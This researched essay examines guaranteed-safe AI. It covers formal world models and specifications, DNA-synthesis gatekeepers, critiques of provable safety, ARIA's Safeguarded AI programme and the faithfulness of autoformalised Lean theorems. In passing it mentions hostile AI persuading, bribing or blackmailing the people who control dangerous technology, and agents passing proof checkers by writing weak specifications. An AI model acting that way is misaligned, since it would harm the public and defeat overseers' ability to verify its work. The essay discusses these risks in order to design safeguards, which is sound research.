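Human behaviour is difficult to model at any level. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that an accurate model of a person would itself be an artificial general intelligence, and it may not be possible to make such a model interpretable. They propose to give the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and have the verifier check every one. A nurse who receives a dose recommendation might follow it, query it or delay it, and the verifier would not need a probability for each response. The proof can be exact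 about every behaviour in the set, but someone has to make an informal judgement about what belongs in it. If the set contains everything a nurse could physically do, it includes giving ten times the dose, and no useful safety property will hold. If it contains only sensible behaviour, the guarantee does not cover a tired nurse who misreads the screen.

A developer can sometimes avoid defining a difficult concept by stating the requirement for the whole system. For example, nobody has a formal definition of what it means for a self-driving car's software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but a formal language can describe a collision in terms of the positions of bodies. The proof still relies on the difficult concept in its domain assumptions, because proving that the car avoids collisions requires assuming something about how often it fails to detect people.

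Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, rather than that it never give harmful advice. This removes the need to predict what the advice will do to people, but it would require finding out what the chatbot believes, which is difficult for a black-box model.

### Sound abstraction and the limits of physics

Level 4 of the world-model scale depends on sound abstraction. A simple model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one if every step the detailed model can take has a matching step in the simple model. Anything the simple model rules out is then impossible in the detailed model too.

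Suppose a patient receives 10 mg of a drug every hour, and between 40% and 60% of the drug in the blood remains from one dose to the next. The detailed model tracks the exact amount just after each dose. The simple model has two states, "25 mg or less" and "more than 25 mg". If the patient has 25 mg or less after one dose, the most they can have after the next is 0.6 × 25 + 10 = 25 mg. The simple model therefore needs no step from the lower state to the higher one, which proves that a patient who starts with none of the drug never has more than 25 mg, however long the treatment lasts.

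With the boundary at 20 mg, the same argument fails because 0.6 × 20 + 10 = 22, which is above the boundary. A simple model with that boundary is sound only if it allows a step from the lower state to the higher one. It may also allow steps that never happen and still be sound, but it can then prove less.

The proof relates the abstraction to the detailed model, so its conclusions about a real patient are only as reliable as the detailed model. If a patient with failing kidneys keeps 80% of the drug each hour, the amount passes 25 mg at the fourth dose and approaches 50 mg with further doses. The abstraction is still sound relative to the detailed model, but that model does not describe this patient.

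Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the most ambitious version of their framework could continue the chain of abstractions down to the basic laws of physics. This would take immense work, but it would leave no lower level to doubt. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on physics may lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that existing theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This is a good answer, since engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, where Einstein's corrections make no practical difference.

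A bigger difficulty is that the laws of physics describe how a state changes, not what the state is. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on what human cells contain, which physics alone does not imply. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that people must infer such facts from data, allowing for uncertainty. For example, no law of physics gives the fraction of the drug that remains in the patient with failing kidneys, so a doctor has to measure it.

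### DNA synthesis as a test case

Laboratories use synthesis machines to make DNA with any sequence they need, for purposes such as research and vaccines, but somebody could also order the genome of a deadly virus. Both sides of the debate over guaranteed safe AI have used this example, though for claims of very different strength.

The weakest of these claims is that a synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues include building such a machine among the tasks they consider fairly easy. The machine would compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof would show that it never makes a listed sequence. The proof needs no biology, because biologists have already put their knowledge into the list, but it gives no protection against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

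In their longer and more ambitious treatment of the example, an AI "bioengineering agent" would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. The world model describes the relationship between molecular structure and disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxic substances, and to accept those with potential health benefits. Some sequences fit both descriptions. Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, but doctors inject small amounts of it to treat muscle spasms. The system can't both accept and reject the gene that encodes the toxin, so somebody has to decide which requirement matters more.

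Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make a still stronger claim. They take a scenario from the Center for AI Safety's survey of catastrophic AI risks, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. In the world they propose, an AI system would not produce a biochemical design unless it was "provably safe for humans", and synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety. Chips, drones and media platforms would also require proofs. In a December 2023 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that by proof he meant that harm should be impossible according to the laws of physics, not that a judge would be persuaded.

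A proof that a sequence is safe for humans would need to establish at least:

- what the sequence does in every kind of cell it might enter, including how its products interact with one another
- whether it could form part of something that infects people, and how easily that would spread
- how immune systems would respond, across people of different ages and states of health
- what the customer might do with the DNA afterwards, such as joining it to other pieces

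Much of the first three items is unknown for most sequences, and the last depends on human intentions. Biologists usually learn such things about a new virus by studying infected cells, animals and patients.

Tegmark and Omohundro also give a general argument that safety must be provable. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement has a proof from some axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. They argue that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. This is reasonable for a computer considered alone, because the axioms can describe every state and every transition. It doesn't extend to DNA and people, where the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms don't rule out harm, perhaps because they omit a fact about biology. In the turnstile example, the proof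 that entries never exceed payments needs the assumption that visitors can't push a locked barrier. If the axioms omitted that assumption, the proof would fail, even though the real barrier would still keep out visitors who hadn't paid.

### The objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of both papers. He argued first that proofs apply to systems of symbols and rules, and that nobody has such a system for the physical world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on part of the electronics that guided the landing. This ruled out certain design errors, but it did not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that a transistor would not fail. By one estimate Dickson cites, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

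He added that the most concerning threats are also the hardest to model. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a proof that a virus is harmless would have to cover years. Misinformation may be even harder to model. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so a proof that a chatbot's answer won't mislead people would have to cover who later sees it and what they already believe.

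Even a model with perfect rules needs data about initial conditions. For example, a team that included Google researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson complained that Dalrymple and colleagues had put this problem in a footnote, even though collecting such data is often the most expensive part of building a model.

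He did not expect AI to remove these obstacles soon. He argued that experts have already spent millions of hours on physics and biology, and that an AI system at the level of a human expert would face the same difficulties. AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems, which makes verification easier. This helps less with world models in biology, where progress also depends on experiments.

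Dickson's last objection is that although anyone can check a mathematical proof of safety, they may not know whether it describes the machine they are using. The buyer of a synthesis machine would have to know that it has the same circuits as the one in the proof and no hidden back door. The user of a chatbot on the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Dickson concluded that such guarantees would need intensive and continuous physical inspections.

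Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that even with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". The developer still has to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather developers spent that effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He thinks proving that synthesised DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

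He also points out that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and that proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact can give irrelevant results. He doubts that people could replace general AI with verified software, because machine learning is better at some tasks. He supports formal verification as one method among several. Dalrymple and colleagues thank him for comments on their paper.

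Some of the people who most fear advanced AI also reject proof as the standard. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the book's website, answers "No". It says that proving a superintelligence would be good is probably impossible even in principle, because the people writing the proof might be wrong about how the world works.

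### The replies

Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They say a world model can include its own uncertainty, and they give a simple formula for how the model's errors add up over time. They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument seems too quick, because a safety proof has to cover every plan in advance, while a planner can watch what happens and correct its mistakes, and an attacker needs only one plan that works.

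The most general answer in these proposals is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. seL4's published list of assumptions is a practical example of this advantage. The advantage is smaller when the world model is a neural network, because its assumptions are hidden in the weights. Making assumptions explicit also does not fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, because threat modelling does this too. A proof adds certainty that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but this helps little when the main doubt is about a premise, such as whether a sequence is harmless.

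Defenders of the framework also pointed out that it allows some risk of failure, since a guarantee can be a bound on a probability. Dickson replied that for something like a synthesis machine, only a bound very close to zero would be of much interest, because one failure could be catastrophic and attackers would be looking for it. In his talk, Tegmark compares the bounds he wants for AI with the limits on side effects that regulators require for drugs, but drug companies get those figures from trials on patients rather than from proofs.

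In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro accepted most of the specific points but concluded that engineers should design systems whose safety is easy to verify. He was more optimistic than Dickson about physics, and argued that known laws cover everything in ordinary life. A proof also does not always require a simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a spring can move, so one can prove that limit without calculating the weight's path.

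He also argued that a proof assistant could certify that a bridge design follows civil engineers' precise rules, so that nobody would have to trust the designer. Another participant objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could probably bring that about while obeying every rule. The objection matters because Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof rests on the threat from hostile AI.

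Omohundro gave up the strongest claim about DNA, agreeing that nobody can yet tell whether an arbitrary sequence is harmful. He proposed instead that machines should make only sequences carrying a digital signature from a body that has approved them. If somebody tampered with a machine, it would erase the cryptographic keys it needs to work. This is an example of what Tegmark and Omohundro call a provable contract, which is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it allows an action. Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 post *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* treats the approach as one part of the wider guaranteed safe family. In a comment on the post, Omohundro suggests that fairly simple hardware of this kind could also hold several parties to a joint agreement, which would help with problems where each party gains by acting selfishly.

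### Physical outcomes and narrower guarantees

The signature proposal changes what has to be proved. The claim is now about which orders a machine will accept, and it no longer mentions harm. The objections affect the two claims differently:

| Objection | "Nothing this machine makes will harm anyone" | "This machine makes only signed sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs cover models, not physical things | Applies | Applies, but engineers can test most of the assumptions |
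| Biology is too complex to model | Applies, and is decisive for now | Applies only to the decision to sign |
| Nobody has the data on starting conditions | Applies | Mostly avoided, because the maker can set the machine's starting state |
| The problem has moved into the world model | Applies | Applies in part, because much of the problem has moved to the people who sign |
| Neural networks are too large to verify | Applies if a network judges the sequences | Avoided, because checking a signature needs no network |
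| The machine may not be the one in the proof | Applies | Applies in full |

The last objection is the most serious for the narrower claim. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells change, which cannot happen in the usual mathematical model of a computer. Makers of synthesis machines would therefore need tamper detection, inspections and a model of the hardware that includes such effects. These are hard engineering problems, but they concern a device that people designed, and engineers can attack samples of it to test the assumptions.

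A guarantee about one synthesiser also doesn't constrain anyone who can buy or build another without the signature check, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards. They also warn that AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who control dangerous technology. The signature scheme is vulnerable to this, because the proof would still hold if a corrupt official signed the smallpox genome.

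Their claim that provably safe systems could counteract every risk in the Center for AI Safety's survey is therefore much stronger than guarantees of this kind support. Such guarantees can ensure that a decision by people takes effect and that nobody bypasses it. For the dosing assistant, a hospital could ask for a proof that the software never sends an order above the label's maximum without a pharmacist's signature. Somebody could write that specification today without defining harm. But it would not have stopped the 90 mg order for the patient who weighed 160 pounds, because that dose was within the limit.

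## What could a verified toolkit certify, and what would it leave to people?

A hospital that wanted a proof about pharmacists' signatures would need experts to write the specification and construct the proof. Such work has been slow; ARIA estimates that verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years. ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme aims to make it fast and cheap by having AI agents do most of it. The programme has changed a lot since it began in 2024, especially in which systems the proofs would cover.

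### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's first director. ARIA now summarises the original aim as showing that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

The programme had three strands. The first was to build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second was machine learning, for which ARIA planned to give one organisation an £18m grant. In the third, teams would use the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

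The machine-learning strand ended in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had each exceeded his expectations. He now thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. ARIA would instead widen the toolkit, which had focused on software that controls physical equipment, to include software and hardware verification, multi-agent systems that people can audit, and "more informal knowledge". When asked for an example of these challenges, Dalrymple chose a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems, and he did not explain what he meant by informal knowledge.

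ARIA then cancelled the next round of physical applications, which were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA said that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that cybersecurity was now more urgent.

Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple, who remains as an adviser. In her May 2026 thesis, she moves the £18m into tooling, puts cybersecurity first, and concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

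These changes make the programme's first targets more like seL4 than like the medical agent in the previous section. A firewall's requirements mostly concern messages and programs, which already have exact descriptions.

### The parts of the toolkit

The toolkit starts with a common modelling language, which would be useful for systems like an insulin pump. The pump's software runs in discrete steps, the patient's blood sugar changes continuously, and meals are unpredictable. Engineers usually describe these in different mathematical languages, which makes it hard to prove anything about the pump and the patient together. ARIA wants a language that can combine these descriptions and represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. A specification might then limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

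A shared database would hold the models, specifications and proofs. An agent could make a change conditional on a proof, and the database would accept a theorem only after a checker had accepted its proof. Every stored theorem would therefore be true, in ARIA's words, "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". Many agents could work on separate copies. If two of their changes conflicted, the database would identify the constraint they violated.

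Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be harder for AI systems to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But an agent that writes its own specification could still pass the checker too easily by making the specification weak.

Some properties are very hard to prove directly, such as the stability of a power grid controlled by a neural network. For these, ARIA proposes certificates, mathematical objects whose existence implies the property and which are much easier to check than to find. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state of a system a number that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and shrinks towards zero as the system runs.

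Suppose a controller has to bring two quantities in a power grid back to normal. Let *x* and *y* be their distances from normal, and suppose that in the model each step works like this:

- new *x* = 0.8 × old *y*
- new *y* = −0.8 × old *x*

If the grid starts at *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, the next step gives *x* = 0 and *y* = −8. Someone watching only *y* might think the controller was making things worse. But the function *V* = *x*² + *y*² falls from 100 to 64 and then to about 41. After each step its value is 0.64*y*² + 0.64*x*², which is 0.64 times the old one. Since *V* shrinks by 36% at every step from any starting point, both quantities must approach normal. A simulation would test only one starting point at a time.

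For a complicated controller, nobody may be able to write such a function by hand, but an AI system can train a neural network to serve as one. A checker then has to confirm that the network's output has the required properties throughout the model. If a fault in the real grid changed both factors of 0.8 to 1.1, *V* would grow by 21% at each step, even though the certificate would still be valid for the model.

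The rest of the tooling work concerns people. One group of projects would help them write specifications, explain what they want and audit the results, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. The start-up HASH leads this area, according to its *Safeguarded AI* (2026). Another group would study how the people affected by a system can help choose which risks are acceptable. It would also study how a regulator or customer can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them, the last problem Dickson raised in the previous section.

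### Trust moves to the specification

There is good evidence that proofs are becoming easier to produce. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which AI models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A team at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

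Google DeepMind has since gone much further with the messaging app Signal's encryption code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to verify the compiled program, instruction by instruction. The agents also drafted the specifications, and people reviewed the 1% of the codebase that the agents flagged.

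A sound checker lets people skip reading those millions of lines, but they still have to read the specification. ARIA's thesis predicts that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People have trusted programs partly because competent programmers wrote, reviewed and tested them. Those programmers also noticed when a requirement made no sense. If agents write the programs and the proofs, fewer people will be in a position to notice such requirements.

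UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the researchers tested their specifications on older versions with known flaws, and the proofs failed, as they should. The specifications were therefore strong enough to exclude those flaws, but the test provides little evidence about kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of. The proofs also covered only parts of the protocol, not the whole app, though Tom's Hardware told readers that the work meant "Signal is safe".

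One of the example projects in ARIA's cybersecurity call shows what a user could learn from a stored theorem. WireGuard is a protocol for encrypted connections, which organisations use to join their devices into a private network. A program called the control plane decides which devices may connect and sends them the keys they need. Suppose a water company uses a verified control plane, and the store contains this theorem in formal language:

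**After any sequence of enrolments, approvals, key changes, policy changes and revocations, the control plane authorises device A to reach device B only if the current policy allows it.**

The theorem covers sequences that testers would probably never try, such as a revocation during a key change followed by a new enrolment. The company's managers might draw several conclusions from it:

| Conclusion | Does it follow? |
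|---|---|
| The control plane never authorises a connection that the policy forbids | Yes, if the company runs the program in the proof and the trusted base is sound |
| Only the right people can reach the pumps | No, because the policy may still list a contractor who left last month |
| The device enrolled as an engineer's laptop really is that laptop | No, because the proof takes identities as given |
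| Nobody can read the traffic | No, because the proof assumes that WireGuard's encryption works |
| A stolen laptop loses access as soon as someone revokes it | No, because other devices may not yet have received the change |
| Engineers with permission can connect | No, because the theorem only forbids connections |

The last row reflects a small difference within ARIA's text. The project description specifies "exactly" the configuration that the authorised connections need, while the sketch of the specification requires that "only" authorised devices can reach the relevant resources. A control plane that connected nobody would satisfy the sketch but not the description. Anyone who wrote a full specification would probably notice this, but a real specification contains many such clauses, and someone who knows what the company wants has to read each one.

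ARIA has planned for such errors. In its call, it warns that specifications may be incomplete, that threat models may omit real attacks and that assumptions may fail in use. It therefore pays for an independent team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to build and verify a system, the attackers have one week to try to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results. ARIA also requires builders to publish their specifications and proofs. These measures are sensible because they test the premises.

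ARIA also limits the call's promise to what it calls "pure cyber", which excludes misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers, physical leaks and the deception of staff. It argues that, within this scope, attackers have nothing left to find if a program's possible behaviours are specified and the program provably stays within them. ARIA cites estimates that attacks without phishing, social engineering or supplier compromise account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of that cost to other defences.

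### From correctness to consistency

In the thesis, Ammann also looks ahead to scientific modelling in fields such as epidemiology, climate science and macroeconomics, where evidence comes from many kinds of sources and scientists may not know what causes what. Ammann suggests, in a single sentence, that this may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency".

A set of statements is consistent if they could all be true together. Suppose three teams make these claims about an outbreak:

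- at most 3,000 people caught the disease
- at most 1% of those who caught it died
- 50 people died

The first two claims imply at most 30 deaths, so at least one of the three is false. A computer can detect this contradiction without new data, but it can't determine which claim is wrong. If the first team raises its limit to 5,000, the claims become consistent, because 5,000 infections and 50 deaths would satisfy all of them. Suppose a survey of blood samples then shows that 10,000 people caught the disease, and the other two claims are true. The revised limit is false, but comparing the three claims could not have revealed the error.

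This makes consistency a much weaker target than correctness. Scientists who share a mistaken assumption can build a consistent model on it. But consistency may be all that a proof can offer in these fields, because proving a model of an epidemic correct would require a complete specification of the epidemic, which nobody has.

A consistency check is still valuable when several teams combine their models, because it can expose conflicts that none of them would notice alone. In the outbreak, one team may have counted only confirmed cases while another included mild ones. Ammann's proposed store would report such a conflict if the teams had formally written down their assumptions.

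The other reason is that, in standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If a developer put the original three claims into a world model, a proof assistant would accept proofs both that nobody died and that everybody did. Any guarantee based on that model would be worthless, even though every step of its proof was valid. Developers should therefore check that their domain assumptions are consistent before relying on proofs that use them. One way is to find a case in which all the assumptions hold, such as the figures of 5,000 and 50 for the revised claims.

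Checks against observations can do more because they use information from outside the model. ARIA wants the toolkit to include monitors that compare incoming data with the model while a system runs. If hospitals confirmed 8,000 infections, a monitor would detect the conflict with the limit of 5,000. But a vague model can also pass these checks. Almost no outbreak in Britain would exceed a limit of 60 million infections, and such a limit would be of little use to planners.

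### What ARIA has funded

The May 2026 thesis comes closest to Dalrymple's "informal knowledge" in its work on interfaces, though it does not use the phrase. Ammann wants people and AI to move easily between "informal intent and formal artifacts", with tools that help people express what they know, even when that knowledge is tacit or divided among several people. These tools would help people put informal knowledge into a formal model, but Ammann does not propose a way to measure whether a specification captures what, for example, a pharmacist knows.

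ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 of which were active in August 2026. The projects are about mathematics, including probability, category theory (an abstract theory of how structures fit together) and certificates for neural controllers. No title mentions informal knowledge or ordinary language, although titles are weak evidence of what researchers do.

In its £20m cybersecurity call, ARIA deliberately excludes most informal claims by asking for systems with a meaningful security specification and rejecting projects whose assurance claims are vague. This is a reasonable way to get useful results by 2027, but it favours the claims that least need help with informal knowledge.

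The supply-chain work led by HASH comes closer. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA says the team is now working with companies to build and test tools. Work like this turns experience into domain assumptions, and the people interviewed are well placed to say where the models are wrong.

ARIA also offers grants through *Scaling Trust*, a call separate from Safeguarded AI, for open-source agents that capture requirements, negotiate and verify protocols in systems with several agents. This covers part of what Dalrymple said about multi-agent systems, though capturing requirements is again the informal part.

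The main news since June 2026 has been ARIA's cybersecurity awards, which fund eight projects with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. More awards may follow, since Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, dates the next decisions 30 November 2026. The first teams were originally due to start on 1 September, so their first cycle of building, attack and review would finish in late October. The attackers' reports should then give the first direct evidence of how well the specifications match what defenders need.

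## How faithfully can machines translate informal mathematics into formal statements?

Researchers have studied how to translate informal intent into formal statements most closely in mathematics, where they call it autoformalisation. An AI system reads a definition, theorem or proof in ordinary mathematical prose and writes it in a formal language such as Lean.

Mathematics is the cleanest test of faithfulness because a theorem about prime numbers makes no claim about the physical world, so there is no world model that could be inadequate. If Lean accepts a proof and the trusted base is sound, the formal theorem is true, and the only question left is whether it means the same as the English one. Mathematicians also agree about the meaning of "prime" far more than doctors agree about the meaning of "dosing error". A machine that mistranslates mathematics will probably have trouble with rules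 about "harm" too, although many everyday rules are simpler than the mathematics in a graduate textbook.

### One theorem, two Lean statements

The extreme value theorem is a standard result from a first course in analysis: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary points, like the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use this theorem to show how a translation can go wrong unnoticed. Here are a faithful and an unfaithful version, adapted from theirs, without the proofs:

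```
theorem attains_max (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x

theorem swapped (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

`attains_max` means that there is a single point *x* where the function is at least as large as it is anywhere else in the set. `swapped` reverses the two quantifiers, so *x* may depend on *y*. This makes the statement trivial, because one can always choose *x* = *y*. It holds even for *f(x) = x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where the function has no largest value. Lean's type checker accepts both statements and a prover can prove both, though the unfaithful one, `swapped`, is easier to prove.

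Another version leaves out `hne`, the condition that the set is not empty. This one is false, because an empty set has no point where the function could reach a maximum, so a failed attempt to prove it would at least give some warning. The English sentence also omits the condition. Mathematicians assume it without thinking, but a faithful translator has to add it.

### Faithfulness as provable equivalence

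There are usually several acceptable ways to formalise a sentence, so Mohammad and Sheikh do not compare a candidate with a single correct answer. They imagine a probability distribution over all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing the sentence. A candidate *F* is ε-faithful if, for a statement *I* drawn from that distribution,

**Pr[Lean's theory proves F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε**

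With ε = 0.05, for example, *F* must be provably equivalent to *I* at least 95% of the time. The definition still depends on informal judgement, since someone has to decide what competent mathematicians would accept, and nobody writes the distribution down.

A more serious problem is that all theorems are provably equivalent to one another. If Lean can prove two statements *A* and *B* separately, it can also prove "if *A* then *B*", because *B* is true regardless, and "if *B* then *A*" for the same reason. Since both `attains_max` and `swapped` are theorems, the definition counts `swapped` as perfectly faithful. Provable equivalence can still distinguish a true statement from a false one, or separate two readings of an open conjecture.

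The method that Mohammad and Sheikh built on this definition partly escapes the problem, because it gives the prover very little time. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes "probes", which are statements that should follow from the English theorem or should be enough to prove it.
2. An autoformaliser translates the probes into Lean.
3. A prover gets up to 30 seconds to derive each probe from the candidate, or the candidate from the probe.
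4. The software compares the results with the pattern that the English theorem should produce.

One probe for the extreme value theorem might be that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a highest value there. This follows from `attains_max` by substitution. A prover that starts from `swapped` would have to prove the probe from scratch, which it may not manage in 30 seconds. Testing both directions matters because checking only that a statement implies what it should would miss statements that are too strong, and the reverse check alone would miss those that are too weak.

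Mohammad and Sheikh call a failure of faithfulness "drift" and identify four main kinds, including swapped quantifiers, missing hypotheses and type coercion. In type coercion, a statement about one kind of object becomes a statement about another. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals −2 for integers but 0 for natural numbers, so changing the type of a formula's variables can change its meaning. The four kinds covered 94% of the drift that people found in 400 outputs of an autoformaliser. To look for each kind, the software makes the corresponding change to the English statement, such as dropping a hypothesis, and prompts a language model for probes that would distinguish the original from the altered version.

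### Results and limits of the probe method

On a benchmark of about 2,000 pairs of English and Lean statements, the method caught 89.6% of the Lean statements whose meaning had drifted from the English, while wrongly flagging 3.0% of faithful ones. A language model that judged each pair directly caught 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate. Type checking alone caught 11.4%. The paper's abstract gives 41.2% for type checking, but its table of results lists that figure for a different check, which tests whether a prover can prove the statement.

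This comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because Mohammad and Sheikh made the benchmark's drifted statements by applying fixed rules, much as their software does when it looks for probes. They also tested the method on 384 real autoformaliser outputs that two experts had labelled. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the method's agreement with the experts was 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the language-model judge and 0.81 between the two experts. This result is more relevant and still good, but it comes from a single workshop paper and needs replication.

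The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. Suppose each probe has a probability of at least α of exposing a given kind of drift. The probability that *k* probes all miss it is then at most *e*<sup>−αk</sup>, which soon becomes tiny. This assumes that the prover always finds a proof when there is one. In the experiments it failed to do so about 7% of the time, so Mohammad and Sheikh subtract a further 0.07 for every probe:

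**P(drift caught) ≥ 1 − e<sup>−αk</sup> − 0.07k**

With 15 probes the last term is 1.05, so the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The experiments used up to 32 probes. Even with the best choice of *k*, the bound is only about 64% for the kind of drift that is easiest to expose (α = 0.62, four probes) and 44% for the hardest (α = 0.31, five probes).

This weakness is easy to repair. If the prover's failures are independent, as the paper's proof assumes, each probe still exposes the drift with probability 0.93α, and more probes always help. The other premises are harder to justify. If the original and drifted statements are both theorems, a perfect prover could derive every correct probe from either one, so no probe would expose the drift and α would be zero. Mohammad and Sheikh expect their method to improve with stronger provers, but for true statements it could get worse.

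The probes are also machine translations, so they can drift as well, and nobody checks them by hand. The autoformaliser whose output the method was meant to improve produced drifted statements 19.4% of the time. When the researchers used the probe scores to choose among four candidates and to request repairs, the rate fell to 10.3%. They recommend the method as a way to decide which statements experts should look at first, not as a replacement for them.

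They acknowledge that their probes miss some drift. Their example is the statement that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, which the autoformaliser translated as a statement about monoids. A monoid is like a group except that its elements need not have inverses. They say that the change makes no difference to any probe, but the statement about monoids is false, so a single well-chosen probe would have caught it. For example, the function that sends a pair of natural numbers (*a*, *b*) to *a + b* has a trivial kernel, because only (0, 0) gives 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

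### Textbook mathematics

The statements in a graduate textbook depend on many earlier definitions, some of which nobody has formalised. Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas*, extracted about 52,000 definitions, theorems, proofs, examples and exercises from 103 such books and recorded which items use which others. Half the items depend on at least 17 layers of definitions.

The best system tested translated 9.8% of the statements correctly, meaning that Lean accepted the translation and a judge considered it faithful. The best figure was 16.7% for definitions and 2.6% for the roughly 700 items with the longest chains. Systems that were good at producing statements Lean accepted were not always good at preserving meaning. The model Kimina had the largest share of accepted statements, 27.3%, but the judge found only 8.4% of those faithful.

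These were open models well behind the current frontier, so the figures are better evidence of which mathematics is hard to translate than of what AI can now do. The judge was also a language model, and in a separate test it agreed with human labels on only 75% of statements and 80% of definitions. Because it judged so few translations correct, errors at that rate could mean the true figure is considerably higher or lower than 9.8%.

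In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models can recognise an unfaithful translation. Four experts spent about eight person-months comparing 460 pairs of English and Lean statements phrase by phrase. They linked each phrase to its counterpart in the other statement, or recorded that it had none, and marked each link as faithful or unfaithful. Models then had to do the same.

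One linear algebra textbook uses **F** for either the real or the complex numbers. ProofNet, a widely used benchmark, included a Lean translation of one of the book's exercises that covered only the complex numbers. Experts approved the translation, and other experts later corrected it. Reading the exercise alone would not reveal the error, because the book explains **F** much earlier.

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the eight models, judged whether a translation contained any defect with an average accuracy of 93.1% across faithful and unfaithful items. But it found all the defects in only 34.3% of the defective translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When there were exactly two, it found one and missed the other in 68% of cases. Someone who repaired the reported defect and then trusted the result would often be left with an unfaithful statement. Even after three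 attempts, a model had on average still not found almost two thirds of the defects.

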